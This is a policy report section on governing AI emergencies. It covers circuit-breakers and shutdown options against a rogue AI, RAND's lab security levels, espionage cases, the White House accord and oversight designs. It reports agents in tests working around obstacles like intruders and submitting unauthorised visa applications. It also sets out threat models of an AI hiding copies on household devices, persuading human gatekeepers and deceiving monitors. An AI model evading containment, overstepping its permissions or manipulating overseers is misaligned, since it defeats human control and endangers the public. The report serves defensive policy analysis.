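Such a rule would have eliminated most of the 29-day delay between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but it would not have helped Australia between June and August, when OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting, which OpenAI says it would support.

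China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing gives Chinese officials a reason to assign responsibility before an incident, but it does not prove that they have a working plan. Chatham House suggests procedures that international bodies can activate without waiting for states to agree. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. The US–China incident channel announced in September could carry a warning between the two governments if both staff it.

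### Containment

Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, especially if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher recommends different responses depending on whether the system is resisting. If several AI systems are reacting to each other too quickly for people to intervene, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt a falling stock market or shut down a nuclear reactor. They stop the process so that engineers can investigate and restart it. He recommends escalation against a system that works to defeat its operators. Officials would authorise each harsher step and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

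| Severity | If the system resists | If it is an accident | Likely decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no serious restriction of infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, points where a person must approve the next step | The developer or data-centre operator |
| Class 1: significant restrictions | Closing parts of networks, cutting off computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Ministers or regulators |
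| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Turning off power and production | Shutdowns across several countries | Heads of government |

A duty officer may not know at first what kind of incident is happening. The agents at Hugging Face were pursuing a test result, which suggests an accident, but they worked around obstacles as a human intruder would. A circuit-breaker that reset itself after ten minutes would have let them continue. A safer circuit-breaker would disconnect the system automatically and require a person to approve the restart. Gruetzemacher adds that a compromised circuit-breaker should also leave the system disconnected.

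Legal authority is weakest for Class 1. The US homeland security secretary's directives don't apply to private data centres, and the energy secretary's powers exist to protect the grid, so they wouldn't clearly cover an AI that didn't interfere with the grid. A government could close this gap by writing a duty to disconnect into its contracts with cloud companies, but the duty would bind only its own suppliers.

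### Shutting down data centres and networks

If an AI had already spread worldwide, isolating one data centre wouldn't stop it. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three more drastic responses that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. He assumes that the AI poses an imminent and catastrophic risk to people and to the survival of the US government.

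The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Many data centres would survive because their walls weaken the pulse, but the electricity grids that people need might not. Other nuclear powers would probably see the explosions as the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

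Shutting down the internet would be less violent but extremely difficult:

- The largest network providers could stop directing traffic, but Washington would need control of nearly all of them at once, and many are outside the United States.
- The operators of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses could switch off its central servers. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep most of the system working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
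- Engineers could disconnect the cables and buildings through which networks exchange traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, and private and satellite links would remain.

Any of these steps would disrupt banking, public safety and the control of power and water systems. The armed forces also use the internet, and they and everyone else would have to search for surviving copies of the AI without internet access.

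Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power the system needs, while a "hunter/killer" program would find and delete it. No one has shown that either tool would work, and either might itself escape control.

Acting early does much less damage. Suppose an uncontrolled AI would cause 100 units of damage. In the first hours, isolating the one data centre where it runs would cause 2 units and stop it, so the order is worthwhile if there is more than a 2 per cent chance that the danger is real. A week later the AI has spread, and an internet shutdown would cause 40 units and have only an even chance of working. The government would then need to be more than 80 per cent sure. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, which he thinks could affect billions of people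 through the loss of medicine, food and water. He concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. If the AI threatened human extinction, leaders might order a shutdown on much weaker evidence, so a false alarm could cause a disaster.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should focus on prevention and on coordinating before a crisis. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on it, so their assessments are not independent where they agree. Few other people have published research on these options.

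### Recovery

A government that restores power and networks too early may bring back the threat. Gruetzemacher therefore puts a separate step between containment and recovery, in which engineers remove the AI or make it harmless. He describes a system that hides copies of itself on household devices and restarts when the news shows that restrictions are easing. Computers could restart in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them. Replacing the affected equipment would be safer but would take a long time and cost much more.

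No official in the United States is clearly responsible for declaring that an AI emergency is over. Businesses would press for an early restart, and the developer would often know the most about the danger but also have the most to gain from an all-clear. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still reviewing past incidents in October, in a review that covered agent tests back to November 2025. A recovery plan could require independent engineers to approve the restart in stages, starting with hospitals and water systems. It should also specify who can reverse that decision if the AI reappears.

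### Resilience and competition

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the country can survive it. A government can prepare backup communications that don't depend on the public internet, stocks of food and medicine, and spare power equipment. A water company can keep staff who know how to open valves and test the water by hand. Staff lose these skills without practice, so operators would need to run plants without AI for a day or two each year.

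Biological defence needs more lead time. Generous and colleagues discuss a distributed system for producing countermeasures quickly if AI makes powerful chemical or biological weapons widely available. They are unsure how well it would work, and note that governments have been reluctant to spend scarce money on threats that may never materialise.

Jackson offers a different reason to fund resilience, aimed at ministries that care mainly about competition with China. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. He therefore expects that adding AI agents to power grids and financial networks will cause a steady run of accidents, most of them far short of catastrophe. In a Deloitte survey he cites, only one in five companies said they had mature arrangements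 for governing autonomous agents. He concludes that countries should try to maximise AI's benefits minus the harm from accidents.

Suppose one country adopts advanced AI immediately, gains 100 a year and loses 40 a year to accidents. A rival starts two years later with the same gain but loses only 20 a year. The first country is ahead until the end of the eighth year, when both have accumulated 480, and the rival leads after that. This assumes the first country cannot use its two-year lead to dominate the other. A planner who expects superintelligence to give a decisive strategic advantage would reject that assumption, and Jackson is writing mainly about futures between great abundance and human extinction.

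The harder objection is that a true superintelligence would find weaknesses that nobody had thought to protect. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, reply that it would still have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. It couldn't send a command through an unplugged cable, for example. Safeguards built on such limits could leave it with only riskier methods, such as persuading people to help. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to their work, adds that successful defences would also protect against a superintelligence controlled by a hostile state or a single company.

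Relying on people still leaves a large risk. Suppose three officers must agree before a dangerous machine can operate, and an AI has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each one. If their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading all three is 0.8 per cent. But if it tries 100 sites with this arrangement, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 55 per cent. An officer who refuses can warn the other sites, so the defence depends on that warning arriving within minutes. In 2026, OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unnoticed for almost 36 hours.

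## Protecting AI laboratories from theft and sabotage

A foreign intelligence service that copied a frontier model could run it without the developer's monitoring, safety filters or off switch. Theft could therefore cause a country to lose its technical lead and put a dangerous system beyond its developer's control. Researchers have described good protection in some detail, but the public knows much less about how well laboratories protect themselves now.

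### What a foreign service would want

Model weights are the obvious target because they hold the results of everything a company spent on training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would pay only to run the finished model, which cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (word fragments). At that price, the $78 million spent on training GPT-4 would have paid to run it on about 12 trillion words.

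A laboratory that is nine months ahead of a foreign rival would lose its lead in model quality as soon as the rival was running a stolen copy of its best model. The laboratory would keep any advantage in chips and experienced staff, so it might pull ahead again with its next model. But if the stolen model could do AI research, the rival could use it to build a successor too.

Training methods are harder to guard than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival two years behind on methods would need eight times as much computing power for the same result. It could remove much of that handicap by learning the right techniques, which someone can pass on in a short conversation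 or read off a screen. Weights take up terabytes, so a company is more likely to notice someone copying them.

A company's plans would show a foreign government how soon it expects its next advance and where it is building data centres. Employees can supply this information, whether an intelligence service recruits them, threatens their relatives or just listens to them talk. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

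An intruder could use the same access for sabotage, corrupting training data or tampering with hardware so that a model fails in ways that look like ordinary faults. A state might do this to keep a lead it had stolen, or to stop a rival's progress.

### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND report introduced five security levels for model weights. Each level should withstand a stronger class of attacker than the last, and RAND describes each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The figures below are approximate upper limits, and the measures come from RAND's work on both weights and methods.

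| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Basic precautions, such as software updates and strong logins |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 | Good industry practice, applied throughout the company |
| 3 | A criminal group of about ten people with $1 million, or an insider | A few closely monitored copies of the weights, ways to use a model without being able to copy it, separated networks and a programme to detect disloyal staff |
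| 4 | An ordinary operation by a leading state service, with 100 people, a year and $10 million | Isolated work areas, vetting to government standards and close checks on suppliers |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | The level 4 measures in their strictest form, with weights on networks that have no outside connection |

RAND based the scale on documents and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier companies. It scored which attackers could carry out which attacks by taking rough averages of expert opinion, so the levels are informed estimates that nobody has tested against a real state operation. The levels also cover only the copying of weights, so a laboratory that scored well might still be open to tampering.

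One defence against copying is to limit how fast data can leave a building, which can give the company time to notice a theft. An intruder who can send out one gigabyte a second can copy a two-terabyte model in about 33 minutes, but at one megabyte a second it takes 23 days. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the model out on a disk. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights.

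The top security levels are hard to reconcile with a commercial service, because customers expect to reach a model online at any hour and the surest protection is a network that nobody outside can reach. A company could isolate its newest model and sell an older one, but it would give up revenue while competitors sold their best models.

### What laboratories claim to have reached

Levels 1 and 2 resemble ordinary good practice, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already follow. For anything beyond that, outsiders rely largely on what companies say about themselves.

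When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on data leaving its systems and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The controls were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state services that target the company specifically. This is closest to level 3 on RAND's scale, but falls short of that level on insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of early 2025 recommended level 4 as a target for a future model that could fully automate AI research. In October 2026 OpenAI said its security programme was designed to protect against insiders, criminals and nation states, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). OpenAI did not say how strong an attacker the programme could withstand.

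None of these statements is an independent finding that a laboratory could withstand attacks by a determined state. The external auditors that companies promised under the White House accord could make such a finding if the companies let them test the defences by attacking them, as well as review written descriptions.

Engineers are still working out what level 5 requires. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out the first version of a standard for AI data centres that could plausibly stop attacks by the most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the US government would have the option of level 5 if it became strategically important. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers who might eventually need the top levels to start planning buildings, vetting programmes and supplier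 checks now, because these take a long time to put in place.

### The Gladstone report

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is one of the most alarming public assessments of laboratory security. Harris and Harris, who run the American consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how the US government might set up and protect its own superintelligence project. They interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and data-centre builders, and toured data centres with former special forces soldiers.

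The best-documented evidence of threats to AI laboratories comes from public cases. Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that gave access to data in its cloud, and a Google engineer took AI secrets for Chinese firms. A jury has since convicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He took thousands of pages of confidential material for China's benefit, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. His lawyers had argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of trade secrets (Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026)). The cases show that spies and thieves are interested in these companies, but none involved the theft of a frontier model's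 weights.

The warning about supply chains is also well founded. American data centres use important components made in China, and Taiwan makes and packages most of the advanced chips. This gives a hostile intelligence service opportunities to plant surveillance or sabotage devices, though it doesn't show that any service has done so. Harris and Harris expect that moving production to the United States would take years.

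Their most quoted sentence is "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated," referring to the Chinese Communist Party. They also relay claims by unnamed insiders that states were regularly stealing leading model weights. Readers can't check this testimony, and parts of the published version are blacked out. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on all its work, which shows that staff were worried but not that they were right. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device*, another whistleblower has since suggested, without offering evidence, that Chinese spies infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic.

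"Penetrated" could mean anything from one informant in a sales office to a full copy of the weights. If states were regularly stealing weights, it would be odd for the best publicly known Chinese models to trail American ones by several months. China might be running stolen models in secret, or might lack the chips to make full use of them. Still, the gap counts against the claim by Harris and Harris that until the laboratories are secure "there is no lead for us to lose". Better security would justify a great deal of spending even if the chance of losing a lead worth billions were only one in five.

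### The OpenAI recording device

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer who is a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, OpenAI found a recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company then installed a camera, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, but the circuit board named in the complaint sells for $14, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*.

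He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors have since made allegations that go well beyond the charge. In October they said that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit the engineer for an AI initiative, and that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers replied that he had an interview for US citizenship in November (The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). A later filing described contact with the Saudi communications minister and more than 160 hours of recordings, which included at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. The defence called him an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, according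 to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times.

But in November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November the judge released him on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

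If the allegations are true, one employee recorded dozens of meetings over about three weeks with equipment that anyone can buy. Controls on copying model weights would not have stopped him. A routine search found the device within about two days of its installation, which suggests that ordinary precautions are worthwhile. Foreign government involvement remains unproven, although senior officials spoke of national security from the first days of the case.

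### Declared penalties for theft and sabotage

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which measures would do most for AI security. The respondents ranked a national deterrence strategy first in importance, ahead of sharing information about incidents. Under this strategy, the government would adopt clear policies to discourage other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. If a foreign service knows beforehand that an operation will bring penalties such as sanctions or a ban on chip sales, it has to weigh them against what it hopes to gain.

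The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services. This gives readers more reason to be wary of its advice on testing and auditing than of this proposal, because no company could sell it.

Penalties deter theft best when combined with good security. Suppose stolen weights are worth $1 billion to a foreign service, its operation has an even chance of succeeding, and the victim has a 25 per cent chance of proving who did it. The expected gain is $500 million, so the penalty must cost the thief more than $2 billion to deter it. If better security cuts the chance of success to 10 per cent, the expected gain falls to $100 million and a penalty above $400 million is enough, which Washington could threaten much more believably.

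Theft and sabotage are hard to prove. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never know, and sabotage can look like an ordinary software fault. The Alfozan case shows the opposite danger, that a state could be punished on suspicion alone. Had the United States promised automatic penalties against any state that spied on a laboratory, officials would have been under pressure to punish Saudi Arabia weeks before prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of espionage. A declaration should therefore specify both the penalty and the strength of evidence required to impose it.

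Governments also spy on each other routinely. CNAS has advised Washington to prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and Beijing would hardly accept a rule against theft from a government that was planning to break it. Sabotage that could kill people is easier to single out for harsher punishment. A declaration that promised modest penalties for spying and severe ones for sabotage would be more credible than one that threatened harsh penalties for both.

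### What security costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that at the top security levels, each researcher would see only part of a project and the company would restrict travel and outside contacts. These restrictions slow research because people solve problems by talking to colleagues in other teams. Protecting methods slows it more than protecting weights does, since most researchers never need to copy the weights but nearly all need to know how the training works.

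Some slowing of research is worth accepting in exchange for better security. Suppose a laboratory has a 12-month lead and a 50 per cent chance of losing all of it to theft over the next year. Ignoring other changes, its expected lead is six months. If strict security cut the chance of theft to 10 per cent, the laboratory could lose up to about five months of progress that year and still have a larger expected lead. If theft is unlikely, much less slowing is justified, which is one reason the unproven claims in the Gladstone report matter.

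The drawbacks of vetting are harder to estimate. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and that Chinese intelligence also exploits the family and financial ties of US citizens. A rule based on nationality would therefore miss some spies while excluding many loyal researchers. It could also drive talented researchers to China. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California whom it suspected of communist sympathies. He left for China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles.

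Gekker and colleagues recommend vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. A sensible version would focus on the few people who can access the model weights, regardless of nationality. The laboratory would ask them about foreign contacts and payments, and require two of them to approve any copying of the weights. The higher levels of vetting would need government help, since companies can't check their employees against intelligence files.

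Tighter rules can also block legitimate scrutiny. On the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information. The three published a letter about their dismissal, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a firing protects a secret or silences a critic. In the Gladstone report, a former researcher says laboratories were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. Security rules could expressly permit employees to report dangers to cleared officials, who might act on the information without making it public.

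### Why security may have to come before a slowdown

A laboratory that finds a worrying fault in its newest model may want to stop and investigate. If it has a nine-month lead and its weights are secure, it can spend six months on the problem and still be three months ahead. If a rival has stolen the model, the rival can keep developing it during those six months, possibly without knowing about the fault. The pause would then give away the lead without making the world safer, and a laboratory that suspected a theft would be tempted not to pause.

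Sharing safety findings raises a similar problem. A report on how a model deceived its monitors would help other developers test their own systems, but it could also teach someone to build a model that deceives monitors. The sender also has to trust the recipient's security, because a thief will target whichever of them is easier to steal from. Laboratories with strong protection for their core methods could share other information more freely, such as test results and descriptions of failures.

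Preventing theft delays a rival less if the rival's own research is close behind. Secrecy also leaves the rival guessing about the laboratory's progress, which is more dangerous if officials have been calling the work a national project. A laboratory can reduce that danger by continuing to publish what its models can do and how they fail, while keeping the weights and training methods secret.

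## Working with AI companies and researchers

Governments can't secure an AI company's laboratory, test its models or contain a runaway system without the company's help, and the company needs things that only a state can provide. How they divide decisions will largely determine who could stop a dangerous project and whether outsiders would know it was dangerous.

### What each side needs

Security agencies depend on frontier AI labs for compute, skilled people and knowledge of what the newest models can do. At the daily rate OpenAI has given, searching its old test records for a year would cost more than $180 million, nearly as much as the Pentagon requested specifically for AI and automation in fiscal 2026. An agency with more money would still lack the experience that engineers gain by training a frontier model.

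Governments have specialist knowledge too. At the 3 December meeting on the White House accord, officials and companies discussed AI companies' recent discoveries relevant to cryptography. They repeated the government's assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA. Codebreaking agencies are well qualified to make that judgement, but they can do so only if AI companies share their discoveries.

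Companies want contracts, electricity, protection from spies and few new rules. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), former Pentagon official Mark Beall cites estimates that the United States could be 64 gigawatts short of the power AGI needs by 2030. The Justice Department's new task force offers protection from foreign states and criminals who might compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The administration also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, which the vice president praised on the day of the industry accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

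### Four ways to divide control

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who sees the models | What happens when safety and speed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The company | The company, auditors it hires and officials it invites | The company chooses, and can abandon the agreement |
| Binding reporting and audits | The company, within legal limits | Regulators and auditors, as far as the law requires | Officials learn of the problem but can stop the work only if the law lets them |
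| Defence contract | The ministry chooses what to buy, and both sides negotiate the terms of use | Military users, sometimes on classified networks | Either side can walk away, so the one that needs the deal less has the advantage |
| Centralised state project | The government, ideally with an independent board | Cleared staff and officials | Leaders can stop the work, but may have started the project to win a race |

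One company can be in several of these arrangements at once. Anthropic, for example, has signed the accord, is subject to California's reporting law and has sold its models to the Pentagon. Chinese companies have less room to bargain, because a 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. There is little public evidence of how Chinese or Russian laboratories and security services divide decisions in practice.

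### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the main voluntary agreement in the United States. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should:

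- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent them from breaking into other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

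The audit commitment leaves a large gap because it calls for an assessment of whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could therefore approve a weak control that worked as designed. If a company tested each model for hacking ability only once, just before release, the auditor could confirm that the test took place even if staff had already used the model internally for three months. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

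Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Axios summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Jay Clayton, the Super Intelligence Force's chair, is to run a working group on the accord with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). But the Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026), so it can't punish a company for breaking a promise.

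Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their companies run many of the data centres that host other firms' models, and in an emergency the government might need them to disconnect a model.

The signatories agreed in December to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. Auditors will therefore start work before the minimum standards are due. The Force's 120-day term ends less than two weeks after the January deadline, so it may have to make its recommendations before anyone has completed a useful audit.

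The accord also leaves companies with the wrong incentives. Suppose releasing a model early has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm worth 100, of which the company would bear 10, and waiting would cost the company 2. The company would release early because its own expected loss from doing so is only 0.5, even though the expected loss to everyone is 5. It would wait if it had to bear more than 40 of the harm. Limiting liability for cyber incidents, as the Force advises, would encourage companies to report them but also reduce the share of the harm they bear. An agency could reconcile these aims by protecting companies that report promptly and leaving the rest fully liable.

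Trump's executive order on terminology, signed the same day, has mostly clerical effects on companies. Its text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not change existing contracts or regulations. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns companies bidding for federal work that a document that doesn't mention "artificial intelligence" may just be using "Super Intelligence" instead.

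### Binding reporting and audits

A legal duty to report would also cover companies that refuse to sign an accord. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed part of such a duty by requiring companies that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the government and disclose the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order never required any particular test, so a company that tested for few dangers would have had little to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

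His administration has since moved partly back towards compulsion. Clayton said in October that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, and told companies whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." One of his examples was Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He also said he did not want to hold developers back, so he may favour a duty to report over a power to stop releases.

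A reporting law has to specify when reports are due. For a state-run project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes reports at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a listed capability, and after each set increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in method. Legislators could apply the same triggers to companies. The size of the set increase greatly affects how often reports are due. The safety frameworks she compares called for new tests after a twofold increase at OpenAI, a fourfold one at Anthropic and a sixfold one at Google DeepMind, so a 64-fold increase would trigger six, three and two sets of tests respectively.

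She also wants the level that triggers a report to be well below the level that triggers a halt. Officials would then have time to consult experts, and a company could report a worrying result without automatically losing its product, which should make honest reporting more likely.

Auditors may be lenient with the companies that pay them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for services other than auditing, and Andersen approved accounts that concealed huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An AI law could create a similar board to inspect the auditors of AI companies, or let a public body choose the auditor and charge the company.

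In the meantime, congressional committees can also demand documents and testimony, and Engadget expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to investigate the AI companies. Investigations help establish what went wrong, but committees work too slowly to warn anyone during an emergency.

### Defence contracts and the Anthropic dispute

A contract gives a ministry access to a company's models and some influence over the company. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A ministry with such a contract learns how the models perform in its own work, which helps it adopt later systems. It may not learn what the company is building next unless the contract requires the company to disclose it.

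The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 showed how relations between a national security establishment and an AI company can break down. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could spy on or sabotage US systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately.

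Anthropic sued in March. In interim rulings that spring, a federal judge in California blocked the measures, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Amodei still went to the White House in September and signed the accord, but its four commitments don't address military use.

Each side had a reasonable argument. The Pentagon held that elected governments and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a commander can't plan an operation around software whose supplier might object partway through. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough to choose targets on their own, and that surveillance law did not yet account for AI's ability to combine scattered personal data. A ministry can refuse to buy on a supplier's terms without treating the supplier as a security threat. Punishment on that scale discourages other companies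 from telling the Pentagon about a model's limits, which it needs to know before it relies on the model.

Both sides could reduce the risk of another break by agreeing how to handle difficult cases before they sign a contract. The contract could list prohibited uses, name a person on each side to resolve disputes, and guarantee service for a fixed period if the relationship ends. It should also keep safety reports separate from commercial bargaining, so that a company disputing its terms would still warn the ministry about a dangerous fault.

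### A centralised state project

A government could also take over frontier development. A US commission on China has recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Beall wants officials to prepare for nationalisation in case private AGI threatens the constitutional order. Hastings-Woodhouse, whose paper sets out how to make a Manhattan-style project safer, notes that a president might create one without formally nationalising anything. The president could use the Defense Production Act to direct so many chips to the project that no company could train a frontier model elsewhere.

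In her design, a civilian-led board of technical experts would decide whether the project could proceed, with legal authority from Congress. It would vote at several checkpoints:

1. before training begins
2. after the main training run, before further refinement
3. before staff use the model inside the project, for example to speed up research
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

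At each checkpoint, the engineers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use. The board could approve the safety case only by a supermajority. Under a two-thirds rule, four members of a nine-member board could block the project. The burden of proof would be similar to that in nuclear power, where American reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

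Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. Pausing is the hardest part of her plan to carry out. A single project wouldn't have a less careful American competitor, but a president who had created it to beat China would be under pressure to lower the standard. To address this, she proposes making the ability to abandon rapid development one of the project's aims from the start.

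Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated person. The project would keep that person away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. Staff would have to justify the halt within an hour or so. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision. Toyota gives its factory workers similar authority to stop a production line.

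Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a spy or a disgruntled employee could misuse this authority. The hour limit keeps the delay short. If 200 people each stopped the run needlessly for an hour once a year, the project would lose about eight days a year. That delay seems worth accepting if even one halt in several years prevented a disaster, though a rival with many agents inside the project could do more damage.

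For slower disagreements, she recommends a process like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel reviews a technical objection. A representative could speak for employees who wished to stay anonymous, and employees could appeal the panel's decision. The original Manhattan Project shows why such a process matters. In July 1945, 70 of its scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan before giving it a public chance to surrender. The petition went through official channels and never reached him.

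Concentrated power is a danger with or without a state project. Beall presents nationalisation as a possible response to companies that amass too much power, but a takeover would give that same power to the executive branch. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan limits this danger by requiring a supermajority of the board to continue past a checkpoint, so no single person could legally push a dangerous model forward. The president alone could still order an immediate halt.

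The strength of that protection depends on who can appoint and dismiss the board. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent. A board that a president could replace at will would be a poor check on him. Centralisation would also remove the rival laboratories where researchers who resign in protest can currently find work, and classification would keep most voters and scientists from learning why they resigned.

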